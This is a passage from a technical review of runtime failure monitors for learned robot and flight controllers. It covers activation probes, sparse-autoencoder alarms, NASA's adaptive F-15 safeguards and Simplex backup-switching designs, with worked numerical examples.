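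The 0.972 probably overstates how well the probe would do on new attempts. Mahato and Ren point out that the attempts used to fit the probe and those used to test it shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, and they call the result "retrospective separability", not prediction. The probe may therefore have worked by matching situations from the data used to fit it. The steps before a failure also tend to come late in an attempt, so a probe could score well by detecting how far the task has progressed.

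When they shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.689. This is still better than guessing, so the probe was not responding only to the black rectangle. They also tried changing the colours, but OpenVLA then succeeded in all 100 attempts, which left no failures to detect. This result is odd because OpenVLA failed 43 of 100 attempts with unaltered images, and it raises some doubt about how comparable the runs are.

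The probe also raised too many alarms. Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the score that 5% of steps exceeded in runs with unaltered images. In those same runs, warnings were active in only 2.63% of steps, but each attempt has so many steps that this still produced an average of 3.32 separate warnings per attempt. Some of these may have been justified, since OpenVLA often fails even with unaltered images, but a supervisor who received about three warnings per attempt would soon ignore them.

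Even a perfect probe would show only that the activations contain information about the coming failure, not that OpenVLA uses that information to choose its movements. Mahato and Ren also did not test whether a monitor given only the camera image would predict failure equally well.

### One monitor for many tasks

Gu and colleagues tested their monitor, SAFE, on tasks that were not in its training data. SAFE uses activations from the policy's last layer and needs only one label per attempt, success or failure, so nobody has to mark when an attempt went wrong. One version scores each step with a small network and adds up the scores. Another uses an LSTM, a network with memory of earlier steps.

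The idea came from a plot of the activations of π0-FAST, a variant of π0, on ten tasks. Activations from failing attempts gathered in one region, which Gu and colleagues call the "failure zone", even when the tasks had different objects and instructions. In one attempt, the activations entered this region only after the robot dropped a pot.

On average across four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark, the version of SAFE that adds up scores had an AUROC of 0.81 on tasks from its training and 0.78 on new ones. A simpler method, which measures whether the activations are closer to stored successes or stored failures, reached 0.81 on the training tasks but 0.74 on new ones. SAFE adds less than a millisecond to each step.

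These figures use the highest score in the whole attempt, including any steps after the robot has dropped the object, so they do not measure how early the alarm comes. Gu and colleagues also marked by hand when the failures happened and found that SAFE could detect many of them early in the attempt, possibly before they happened.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe's score does not explain the alarm, and its weights help little because superposition mixes several quantities in each activation. MIND, a method by Ahmed and colleagues, addresses this by first separating the activations into *features* with a *sparse autoencoder*.

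A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number is the strength of one feature, and each feature has its own direction. Adding up the directions, each multiplied by its strength, approximately rebuilds the original activations. Training minimises

(error in the rebuilt activations)² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

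where a larger λ leaves fewer features active. The training needs no labels.

The earlier example of five quantities squeezed into two numbers shows why the second term helps. Quantity B at full strength produces the pair (0.31, 0.95). An autoencoder with the right five directions can rebuild this pair from B alone, at a strength of 1. It can also rebuild the pair exactly by mixing B's two neighbours, each at a strength of 1.62, but those strengths add up to 3.24. The penalty therefore favours B alone, the quantity that was present.

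For OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues turned 4,096 activations in layer 20 into 16,384 features, of which about 50 are active at a time.

### Naming features and testing them by clamping

Before looking at any features, Ahmed and colleagues listed concepts that describe either the current state, such as "bowl grasped", or the next movement, such as "gripper closing next". They name a feature after a concept only if the concept is true at least 90% of the times the feature is active, and the feature is active at least 5% of the times the concept is true. The name then has to pass the same test on new attempts. For OpenVLA, these included a task that was not used to fit the autoencoder or choose the names. No individual unit in the policy qualified for a name under this rule.

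A feature is named for a concept it occurs with, but the policy may not act through that feature. To test whether it does, Ahmed and colleagues *clamped* the feature, fixing it at 1.5 times its highest recorded strength while the robot ran in simulation. For 12 of the 14 movements tested in OpenVLA, clamping the feature named for the movement raised the share of steps in which the robot moved that way from at most 25% to at least 92%. Clamping other features, or a random direction in the activations, had little effect.

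In π0.5, a newer relative of π0, the effect was reversed. Clamping the feature named for movement along +x cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. The feature predicts movement along +x, but strengthening it pushes the arm the other way. Ahmed and colleagues found the same reversal in probes trained with labels, so they attribute it to how π0.5 encodes its movements rather than to a misnamed feature. An engineer who strengthened the feature to correct the robot's movement would increase the error.

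### An alarm that splits into named causes

MIND's alarm is a linear probe on the named features. It records whether each feature is active now, how often it was active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it switched on or off. The alarm sounds when the weighted sum of these values stays above a threshold for three frames.

Because the score is a sum, it divides exactly into one part per measurement:

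contribution = weight × (current value − average value in successful attempts)

Suppose the "bowl grasped" feature has a weight of −5 and is active in 60% of recent frames in an average successful attempt. If it is not active in any recent frame of the current attempt, it adds −5 × (0 − 0.6) = 3.0 to the score. If "gripper closing next" has a weight of 2 and is active in 50% of frames instead of the usual 10%, it adds 0.8. The score is then 3.8 above the successful average, mostly because of the missing grasp. A language model turns the largest contributions into a short note for the operator.

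On four simulated tasks with π0.5, MIND had an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for a similar monitor that read the raw activations. MIND caught 99% of the failures, compared with 95%, and raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts, compared with 6%. The AUROCs are effectively tied, and because the test had only 88 successful attempts, the difference in false alarms is about three versus five. So using named features did not reduce accuracy here, but the evidence that it improves accuracy is weak. MIND's median alarm came 10 steps after the attempt started to go wrong, compared with 25 for the monitor that read the raw activations.

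Ahmed and colleagues came closer to testing prediction when they scored only the opening frames from LingBot-VLA, a policy that controls two arms. MIND's AUROC was 0.72 on pressing a bell and 0.58 on lifting a pot. Most of the pot failures came later, after both arms had grasped the pot, so the opening frames gave little sign of them.

The results on a physical arm were weaker. One task was to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, and the other was to stack cups. The main version of MIND had AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.60, with margins of error that include 0.5, the level of guessing. Ahmed and colleagues had also specified several variants in advance. The best variant on the stove task caught 8 of 11 failures, and a different variant, the best on the cups, caught 8 of 14. Each raised one false alarm in 8 successes. On the cups, the alarm sounded in all six attempts that failed at the second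 cup but in none of the four that failed at the first. Choosing the best variant after seeing the results makes both detection rates somewhat optimistic.

Ahmed and colleagues blame the short recordings. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong. When they cut their OpenVLA data to the same number of attempts but kept the full recordings, the median AUROC was still between 0.86 and 1.00. On the stove task, the median alarm came two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, which was about when the attempt went wrong.

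### What the explanations prove

Dividing the score into contributions from each feature shows which features raised it, but not whether those features caused the robot to fail. To show that they did, researchers would have to correct a feature during a failing attempt and see whether the robot then succeeded. Ahmed and colleagues clamped features only to check that they affect movement, and only in simulation.

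An inactive feature can also mislead. The naming rule allows a feature to be labeled "bowl grasped" even if it is inactive 95% of the time that the robot holds the bowl. Many named features are active more often than this minimum, but the inactivity of a feature near the minimum is weak evidence about whether the network has registered the grasp.

The notes were often wrong about the type of failure. For OpenVLA, they gave the right type in 15 of 48 cases, while a simple rule applied to the same features was right in 16. On the stove task, the notes were right in 3 of the 8 failures that could be checked. They often described a lid that the robot had never grasped as one it had failed to place, because the features for holding the lid became active briefly even when the hand was empty. An engineer can use such a note to decide which part of a recording to look at first, but not what to repair.

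### Monitors that read actions or the scene

Other monitors don't use the activations. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes one called Sentinel, which has two parts. The first, STAC, checks whether the policy's successive plans are consistent. Each new action chunk overlaps with the previous one, and in a normal attempt the two should roughly agree. But if the policy samples its actions at random, two chunks can differ while both are good, as with redundant computers, so comparing them directly could raise a false alarm. STAC instead samples many chunks each time, compares each set statistically with the previous one, and adds up the differences over the attempt.

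STAC often misses failures in which the robot steadily does the wrong thing. Agia (2026) reports in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that STAC caught 44% of failures in simulated tests designed to produce mainly this kind. Sentinel's second part therefore uses a general vision-language model to assess from video whether the robot is making progress. With both parts, Sentinel caught 93% of the failures but raised 7% more false alarms. The model took an average of 14 seconds to answer, which is acceptable for a stalled robot but not for one about to hit something. On a real robot that pushed a chair, Sentinel caught all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successes. Agia notes that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and is not designed to predict them.

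*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a method that needs no failed attempts. It learns what successful attempts look like from the camera images and the robot's position. Its best-performing score, logpZO, comes from a network trained to turn observations from successful attempts into noise that follows a bell curve. The network tends to turn unfamiliar observations into unusually large values, and the method raises an alarm when these exceed a limit that varies over the attempt.

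Xu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing would score 50%. FAIL-Detect's best scores in each test averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots, and it took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 for STAC. But, as is usual for familiarity monitors, most versions of the method became much less accurate in new conditions, when the real robots had to fold a crumpled towel or wipe up a spill with a green towel they had never seen. Some versions marked nearly every attempt as a failure. Xu and colleagues reduced the problem by setting new limits from successful attempts in the new conditions, but an engineer would need to have such attempts.

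*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) computes two numbers from the policy's actions. One is the average squared difference between the overlapping parts of consecutive chunks, and the other is the size of the current chunk. Suppose a policy plans to move the gripper 2, 2 and 1 centimetres over the next three steps. It carries out the first movement and then plans 2, 1 and 0. The overlapping parts are both 2 and 1, so the difference is 0, and the size of the new chunk is √(2² + 1² + 0²), or about 2.2. If the new plan were −2, −3 and −3, the difference would be 16 and the size about 4.7. A small network, trained on successes and failures, takes these two numbers, the time elapsed and a description of the task, and outputs a probability of failure.

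### Activations against actions

Huang and colleagues argue that a policy's activations mix the appearance of the scene with the behaviour of the policy. A probe trained on a few kitchens might learn that a certain counter goes with failure, and this would not help in another kitchen. They compared ActProbe with SAFE and other monitors, using only the first quarter of each attempt. These are the AUROCs on new tasks, for four policies:

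| Monitor | Reads | π0 | OpenVLA | GR00T | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActProbe | Actions and task description | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| SAFE | Activations | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| STAC with one sample | Actions | 0.65 | – | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| logpZO | Actions | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

On tasks the monitors were not trained on, ActProbe averaged 0.74 and SAFE 0.65. On tasks they were trained on, the two scored about the same, and SAFE was ahead for OpenVLA, 0.81 to 0.76. So SAFE's score fell much more than ActProbe's when the tasks changed, as expected from Huang and colleagues' argument.

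In Gu and colleagues' own tests, SAFE lost only 0.03 on new tasks. A possible explanation is that they scored whole attempts, and the failure itself may affect the activations in a similar way in every kitchen, whereas early in an attempt the activations may reflect little except the scene. Neither group tested this explanation directly, which would require changing the look of the scene while keeping the robot's behaviour the same.

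Each group also found its own monitor to be the best, and both adapted the competing monitors. Xu and colleagues designed logpZO for observations, but Gu and colleagues gave it the policy's activations, and Huang and colleagues gave it actions. Gu and colleagues ran STAC with 10 samples instead of the 256 that Xu and colleagues used, yet it still narrowly beat SAFE on new tasks with π0-FAST. Neither comparison included the part of Sentinel that analyzes the video.

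ActProbe relies on the task description as well as the actions. When Huang and colleagues removed the description in a test with GR00T, ActProbe's AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.61 on pick-and-place tasks, where SAFE scored 0.69, and from 0.82 to 0.63 on coffee-making tasks, where SAFE scored 0.77. ActProbe still outperformed SAFE on tasks such as turning appliances on or off.

Actions also leave out information that a monitor may need. When the tank's level is steady and 60 centimetres too low, the controller correctly raises the inflow by 0.40 cubic metres a minute. When the level is steady and 50 centimetres too high, the controller gives the same command, and the tank overflows. A monitor that sees only this command cannot tell the two cases apart. The activations differ, however. They are 0.8 and 0 when the level is too low, which the probe described earlier scores at almost 0, and 0 and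 0.5 when it is too high, which the probe scores at 0.95. But a monitor that reads only actions also works with policies whose developers do not give access to the activations.

### From simulated failures to a real robot

Engineers who lack real failures could train a monitor on simulated ones. Huang and colleagues tested this on a humanoid robot that made 12 attempts to pick up a pear and 12 to pick up a milk carton. They trained the monitors and set the thresholds entirely in simulation, on a different robot. A monitor's output was correct if it raised an alarm in a failed attempt or raised no alarm in a successful one. ActProbe was correct in 11 of the 24 attempts, SAFE in 5 and the one-sample version of STAC in 1.

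ActProbe did best, but none of these results is good. If one monitor always raised an alarm and another never did, at least one of them would be right in 12 or more of the 24 attempts. STAC was wrong in 23 of them, which suggests that its threshold did not suit the new robot, whatever the quality of its score.

Ahmed and colleagues trained their monitors for the stove and the cups on the real arm and got better results, but they needed 25 real failures. Nobody can collect 25 crashes of a new aircraft, so such a monitor for one would have to learn mostly from simulated failures.

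## Monitoring a network that keeps learning: NASA's F-15 flight controller

In the 2000s, NASA used simulated failures to test a learned controller on a piloted aircraft. Engineers at its Dryden Flight Research Center in California programmed a modified F-15's flight computers to imitate jammed or damaged control surfaces, and the pilot chose each failure from a cockpit menu. According to NASA's *837 in Flight with the Intelligent Flight Control System on Board* (2003), the aim was to help a pilot keep control and land safely after such damage. Unlike the robot policies, the controller's neural networks kept changing their weights during flight.

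### Two generations of networks

A conventional flight controller depends on a description of how the aircraft responds, such as how fast the nose rises when the tail surfaces move by one degree, and damage makes that description wrong. In the first generation of the F-15 system, which Williams describes in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*, a network helped supply corrected values. In the second, networks adjusted the commands directly. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* reports that in 2006 the network learned in flight while the flight computers simulated failures.

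The second-generation controller repeats four steps:

1. A reference model converts the pilot's stick movement into the rotation that a well-behaved aircraft would make.
2. A simplified model of the F-15 calculates the surface movements needed to produce that rotation.
3. Ordinary feedback adds a correction based on the difference between the desired and actual rotation.
4. A network adds a second correction, and uses the same difference to adjust its weights.

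There are separate networks for roll, pitch and yaw. Each is a single weighted sum of its inputs. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* (2008), gives the rule that changes each weight w, 80 times a second:

dw/dt = −G (Z·b + L·|Z|·w)

Here b is the input that the weight multiplies. Z is the learning signal, which combines the current error with its integral and rate of change. G sets the speed of learning. The term with L pulls the weight back towards zero, which limits its growth.

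Suppose b is 1, G is 0.2, L is 0.1 and Z stays at −0.5. A weight that starts at zero first grows by 0.1 a second. The pull towards zero increases with the weight, and the two terms cancel when the weight reaches 10. Normally the error shrinks as the weight grows, so learning stops much earlier. The engineers also set a dead zone so that the network ignored errors up to 20% larger than those in simulated manoeuvres without a failure. They put fixed limits on the weights as well.

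Engineers can interpret these weights, unlike most weights in a deep network. For example, one of the seven pitch weights in effect changes how strongly the controller reacts to a pitch error. But its correct value depends on the damage, so engineers can't specify it before the flight.

### What happened in flight

In the first failure, a stabilator, one of the movable tail surfaces, behaved as if it had jammed. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that learning generally improved the pitch response. However, the aircraft tended to oscillate in roll, with the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforcing each other.

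Bosworth then tested a failure that made the aircraft less stable. The F-15 had canards, small surfaces ahead of the wings, which normally move with the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The flight computers multiplied this movement by a negative number, so that the canards moved the wrong way. Bosworth measured how far the strength of the pitch feedback could fall before the aircraft became unstable. Converted from decibels to percentages, the margins were:

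| Canard multiplier | Margin without learning | Margin with learning |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% |
| −1.75 | 7% | not yet flown |

Learning helped most with the larger failures, but the weights did not clearly settle. They changed most when the pilot moved the stick back and forth faster and faster to measure the aircraft's response. No aircraft could have followed the fastest movements, but the network treated the difference between the commanded and actual response as an error to correct. When the pilot repeated the test at −1.5, the weights kept changing and one reached its limit.

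After the second test, the aircraft matched the reference model more closely, but a smaller increase in feedback strength would now make it unstable. The learning rule did not measure how close the aircraft was to this instability, so it would respond only once oscillations began. Bosworth warns that stronger feedback could eventually make the aircraft's structure vibrate. Tracking error alone could therefore mislead a monitor, because it fell while the aircraft moved closer to this kind of instability.

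### A boundary around normal flight

Researchers proposed several monitors for these networks and tested them in simulators. In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems* (2004), Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues used *support vector data description*, which learns a boundary around normal data without examples of failure. They applied it to the data entering a first-generation network.

In its simplest form, the method finds the smallest sphere that contains all the normal data points x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. It minimises R² while keeping |xᵢ − a|² ≤ R² for every point, where a is the centre and R is the radius. The centre is a weighted average of the points:

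a = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ

The α values are never negative and add up to 1. Most are zero, because only points on the surface of the sphere determine its position. The monitor raises an alarm if a new point lies outside the sphere.

Like a box around activations, a sphere can contain a lot of empty space. If a single measurement was always either 0 or 4 in normal flight, the sphere is the interval from 0 to 4, and its centre is 2, a value that never occurred. The method therefore replaces ordinary distance with one based on a measure of similarity:

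K(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|²/s²)

This is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for distant ones. The monitor now accepts a point z if

1 − 2 Σ αᵢK(z, xᵢ) + Σ αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ R²

With s = 1, the two normal values each have an α of 0.5, and the limit, R², is 0.5. A reading of 2 gives 1.46, so the monitor raises an alarm. But a reading of 0.1 gives 0.51, which is just over the limit and also raises an alarm. A limit of 0.6 would accept readings within about 0.3 of either normal value.

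Liu and colleagues learned their boundary from 800 points recorded during 40 seconds of simulated flight without a failure. Each point had seven numbers, including speed, altitude and three errors in the controller's description of the aircraft. They then simulated two ten-second flights, each with a failure halfway through. In one, the left stabilator jammed at 3 degrees. In the other, the right aileron, a movable surface on the wing, lost half its area. The novelty score rose after both failures, but more for the damaged aileron.

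These results show that the monitor can react to serious damage, but 40 seconds is too short to cover much of what a healthy aircraft does. Liu and colleagues graphed the scores but did not give a false-alarm rate.

Computing time was another obstacle. Liu (2005), in *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, reduced it by dividing the data into parts and combining the results. For n data points, the number of steps then grows as n^(3/2) log n instead of n³. With 800 points, ignoring constant factors, that is about 200,000 steps instead of about 500 million.

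### Checking whether learning settles

Liu and colleagues also monitored the learning itself, using a method named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. An engineer defines a quantity V that is zero when the system is in the desired state and positive otherwise. If V never increases, a system that starts near that state stays near it, and it also approaches that state if V always decreases.

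Suppose a weight should be 2 but starts at 0, and V is the squared distance from 2. If each update removes half the remaining error, the weight goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and V falls from 4 to 1, 0.25 and 0.06. If each correction is instead 2.5 times too large, the weight jumps to 5 and then to −2.5, and V rises to 9 and 20.25. A monitor that computes V at every step can detect this rise before the weight becomes very large.

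Nobody knows the correct weights in the real controller, so Liu and colleagues compared distances within the network with distances in the data it was learning. They combined these into four quantities, which react to different aspects of the learning. All four stayed low before the failures and spiked when they occurred. After the stabilator jammed, the quantities fell close to zero within about 50 data points, or two and a half seconds, but they took longer to fall after the aileron damage.

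*Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks* (Yerramalla, 2005) also presents a way to predict how many learning cycles the network needs to settle after a disturbance of a given size. A pilot or a backup system could use this prediction to decide how long to wait. But Yerramalla's proofs of convergence apply only to data that do not change over time. For changing data, the monitor has to check the learning as it happens.

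A network can settle completely on the wrong values, for example if a faulty sensor consistently reads 5 degrees too high. Yerramalla calls the stability of learning a "heuristic measure of correctness". In Bosworth's flights, by contrast, the aircraft became more stable although the weights had not settled.

### Error bars and the validity index

Other monitors estimate how reliable each output is. Gupta and Schumann, in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers* (2004), calculated a range that should contain the correct output with 95% probability. Their method is Bayesian, which means it considers the range of weights that are plausible given the data so far, instead of one fixed set. If a weight has a standard deviation of 0.1 and its input is 3, its contribution to the output has a standard deviation of 0.3, which gives a 95% range of about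 0.6 on either side.

In a simulated flight without a failure, the range widened briefly when the pilot moved the stick and narrowed again as the network adapted. It was much wider when a control surface jammed, and widest when the damage brought the aircraft close to instability. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues found that after a simulated canard failure, the range widened, then narrowed as the network learned from the pilot's further commands.

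Liu's *validity index* serves a similar purpose for the first-generation network. It uses statistics collected during learning to rate how much each output can be trusted. Low ratings indicate regions where the network has received little data or has not yet learned the data well.

### Alarms when the network is needed most

When a surface jams, the novelty score rises, the Lyapunov quantities spike and the error bars widen. All three monitors are working correctly, but they are reacting to the kind of damage the network is meant to handle. If any of these alarms switched the network off, the pilot would lose its help just after the failure.

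Liu and colleagues proposed using the novelty detector as a filter to keep abnormal data out of the network. But after a stabilator jams, the network must learn from the abnormal data. In *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, Liu, Cukic and colleagues (2006) therefore separated brief disturbances from real failures by how large the abnormality was and how long it lasted. This can keep brief sensor noise out of the training data, but waiting to see whether an abnormality lasts also delays the network's response to real damage.

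The stability monitor suits a network that learns from each data point as it arrives, but the 2006 paper reports that it does not suit one that collects data in a buffer and learns from them together. For that kind of learning, the paper uses the validity index instead. It concludes that no single aspect of such a system is likely to be a reliable sign of correct operation.

None of these monitors measures whether the aircraft would fly better without the network. At a canard multiplier of −1.5, switching the network off would have cut the margin from 44% to 18%. In other cases, switching it off may matter little. When Gupta and colleagues compared simulations with the network on and off, the network noticeably reduced the initial pitch disturbance if the canards moved the wrong way, but made essentially no difference if they moved too far in the right direction. An engineer can make this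 comparison in a simulator, but a damaged aircraft can't fly with the network on and off at the same time.

### What guarded the flights

The flight-test engineers needed protection that did not depend on judging whether the network was learning correctly. Larson, Burken and colleagues explain in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (2009) that the network ran on a research computer with no redundancy, while the conventional controller ran on four redundant channels. The engineers' main worry was a *hardover*, a sudden, sustained command that pushes a control surface towards its limit. A hardware fault or bad learning could cause one, and the aircraft needed the same protection in both cases.

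The first safeguard was a set of fixed limits on quantities such as speed, altitude, rotation and acceleration. If the aircraft crossed one, the flight computers disconnected the network and returned to the conventional controller. In a simulated pitch hardover, they disconnected it at 6 g, or six times the acceleration of gravity, but the aircraft was already rotating, and its momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, the computers never disconnected the network, because the sideways acceleration stayed just within its limit. The response was still unacceptable, because the pilot had asked that disconnecting the network change the sideways acceleration by no more than 0.5 g.

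The engineers therefore added a *floating limiter*, which checks the network's commands instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. It places a window around the current command. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the control surfaces can move. The window slowly follows the command, and if the command reaches an edge, three things happen:

1. The limiter holds the command at the edge of the window.
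2. It signals the network to stop learning.
3. If the command stays at the edge too long, the flight computers disconnect the network. The time allowed was 0.1 seconds for pitch and 0.25 seconds for roll and yaw.

Suppose the window extends 50 units on either side of a command of zero and can move by 1 unit a second. If the network suddenly outputs a command of 300 units, the limiter passes on only about 50, and a tenth of a second later it disconnects the network. If the network instead outputs 40 units and then −40, the limiter passes both commands unchanged.

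In simulation, the difference was large:

| Simulated pitch hardover | Peak without floating limiter | Peak with floating limiter |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits only, then floating limiter | 10.5 g | 2.3 g |
| Canards reversed at half strength | 11 g | 2.5 g |
| Left stabilator locked | 8.5 g | 2.5 g |

In the canard case, the forces on the front of the fuselage exceeded 200% of the design limit without the floating limiter and stayed well below 80% with it. Larson and colleagues checked many such cases by simulating a hardover at every half-second of a manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 simulations. They flew a test only if its simulated forces did not exceed 80% of the design limit, or if further simulations with a pilot's recorded stick movements brought the forces down.

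The limiter was sometimes too sensitive. In a few simulations, it disconnected the network during the manoeuvre or moments after the network was switched on, usually with the most severe failures, when the network was most useful. The engineers avoided this in simulation by replacing scripted stick movements with ones recorded from a human pilot, who compensated for the aircraft's reduced stability.

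They also varied the window's settings over time. It was tight when the network was first switched on, moved faster for about three seconds after a failure, and changed again once the aircraft had adjusted. The settings also depended on the type and size of the failure, which the test team knew because it had chosen the failure in advance. After real damage, another system would have to identify the failure before choosing the right settings.

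A floating limiter also lets slow changes through. In a piloted simulator test without any failure, four of the yaw network's weights kept growing throughout, and so did its command. The aircraft still handled well, the weights stayed much smaller than 1, and switching the network off caused only a slight yaw movement. An alarm for growing weights would have interrupted a test in which the aircraft was flying well. But if the growth had continued, the limiter's window could have followed the command up to a separate fixed limit. Larson and colleagues displayed the weights in the control room, where engineers could see such a trend.

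### A frozen network on the runway

NASA researchers later worked on monitoring a network whose weights do not change. The network uses images from a camera on an aircraft's wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and its heading error. A simple controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft as it taxis.

He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (2022), combined two tools, SYSAI and R2U2. Before the aircraft enters service, SYSAI uses a flight simulator to build a statistical model of when the system succeeds. Because each run along the runway takes about three minutes, SYSAI concentrates on conditions near the boundary between success and failure, where another run is most informative. R2U2 then checks rules based on these results while the aircraft is moving.

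The simulations revealed weaknesses that nobody had specified as faults. When He and colleagues required the aircraft to stay within 40 feet of the centreline, about half the runs succeeded, and starting to the left of the line was safer than starting to the right. Because all the training images came from 9 a.m., performance was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Earlier images were too dark, and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's shadow lay across the runway.

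*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) turns such findings into rules. One allows the system to operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. The cutoff seems late, since the paper reports that performance drops after 2 p.m. Time of day is also an imperfect substitute for measuring the light, because shadows at the same hour differ between summer and winter.

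Simulation is useful for choosing the monitor's rules. To imitate dirt on the camera lens, He and colleagues covered parts of the simulated image with a black square. The square did little harm in most positions, but it could make the system fail when it was near the horizon or close to the front wheel. A monitor that raised an alarm for every speck would therefore produce many false alarms. He and Schumann also compared two networks and found that the first performed better overall, but the second was less sensitive to dirt. Their monitor switches to the second network when dirt covers an area that is critical for the first, and to a conventional backup if neither network is suitable. Another rule prevents it from switching back and forth too often.

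Many of the rules are *temporal*, meaning they depend on how long a condition lasts. One raises an alarm if the heading error exceeds 10 degrees for about ten seconds, so a brief error does not trigger it. But in ten seconds, an aircraft heading 10 degrees off course at the maximum permitted speed of 5 metres a second moves almost 9 metres sideways.

He and Schumann report how the networks performed in different conditions, but not how many failures the monitor caught or how many false alarms it raised. Several rules rely on the network's own estimates. If those estimates consistently place the aircraft on the centreline when it is 30 feet to the right, the rule against drifting right will not trigger an alarm. Some rules use other measurements, such as wheel speed and satellite navigation, but He and Schumann do not treat the navigation readings as verified either.

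## Monitoring the physical system and switching to a backup controller

The limits that protected the F-15 did not depend on whether its network was learning correctly. Engineers can take the same approach with other learned controllers. They monitor the physical system without diagnosing the network, and check only whether a simpler controller could still bring the system back to safety. If recovery is about to become impossible, the simpler controller takes over.

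With this approach, engineers don't have to specify what a network's activations should be. It also works the same way whether a bad command comes from a flipped bit, a gap in the training or an unlucky random choice. In the overfull tank example, examining the network revealed no fault, but a monitor programmed with the height of the rim and how long the inflow valve takes to close can still shut the valve in time.

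### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is the *Simplex architecture*, which engineers first proposed for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems. It has four parts:

1. The learned controller runs the plant most of the time. It may perform very well, but nobody has proved it safe.
2. The backup controller is simpler, and engineers have verified that it keeps the plant safe from a known set of states.
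3. The switching rule determines when the backup takes over.
4. The return rule determines when the learned controller may resume.

The rule for returning control to the neural network has to be stricter than the rule for switching to the backup. If both used the same boundary, control could pass back and forth many times a second. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a system unstable.

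A backup controller does not have to complete the mission. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes backups that complete the mission in a simpler way from those that only prevent a particular danger. A satellite's backup, for example, might turn the solar panels towards the Sun and contact the ground.

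### How much room the backup needs

The *recoverable set* contains the plant states from which the backup controller can still keep the plant safe. Suppose a learned controller drives a car towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup brakes at 5 m/s². Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2 × 5) metres, so at 20 m/s the car's state is recoverable if the obstacle is at least 40 metres away.

The monitor cannot wait until only 40 metres remain. If 0.2 seconds pass before the brakes act, the car travels another 4 metres, so it needs 44. The learned controller is also still in charge during the delay, and it may be doing the wrong thing. With a delay τ, an acceleration a during the delay and braking b, the distance needed is

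d = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/(2b)

If the car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during the delay, it travels 4.04 metres and reaches 20.4 m/s. Braking then takes another 41.6 metres, so the switching rule at 20 m/s is to brake when the distance falls to about 45.7 metres. The rule for returning to the main controller might require 60 metres.

A limit on the present state alone makes no such allowance, so the F-15's 6 g limit tripped too late in the simulated pitch hardover.

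The gap required also depends on how the obstacle is moving. If it is another car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake no harder than 5 m/s², it needs at least 40 metres to stop, so a gap of 5.7 metres is enough. If it can brake at 8 m/s², it can stop in 25 metres, and the gap has to be 20.7 metres. If an engineer underestimates how hard the other car can brake, the switching rule will trigger too late.

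### Reachable sets

For a plant more complicated than a car on a straight road, engineers can compute the rule from the *reachable set*, which contains every state the plant could enter within a given time. In the braking example, suppose the network may command anything from full braking to an acceleration of 2 m/s². After 0.2 seconds, the car's speed is between 19 and 20.4 m/s, and it has travelled between 3.9 and 4.04 metres. The monitor switches if any state in this set is unrecoverable. The worst case combines the highest speed and the longest distance, which gives the same 45.7 metres.

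This calculation requires a model of the plant and limits on the commands, but no knowledge of how the network chooses them. The exact set becomes hard to compute as the number of interacting quantities grows, so programs usually enclose it in a simpler, larger shape. The extra space causes unnecessary switches to the backup controller, unlike extra space in a box around normal activations, which causes missed detections. Nesti and colleagues caution that reachability calculations can require too much memory and processing for a real-time system.

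### Barrier functions

A *barrier function* replaces the calculation of future states with a test on the present state and command. It assigns a number B(x) to each plant state x. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give three conditions:

1. B(x) ≥ 0 for every state in which the plant may start.
2. B(x) < 0 for every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B(x) ≥ 0, dB/dt + α(B(x)) ≥ 0.

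The plant's equations and the command determine dB/dt. The function α increases with B and is zero when B is zero. B may therefore fall quickly while it is large, but only more and more slowly as it approaches zero. It never becomes negative, so the plant never enters an unsafe state.

For the car, ignoring the delay, B can be the distance to spare after full braking, d − v²/10. If α(B) is simply B, the third condition limits the acceleration to at most 5(B/v − 1). At 20 m/s, this gives:

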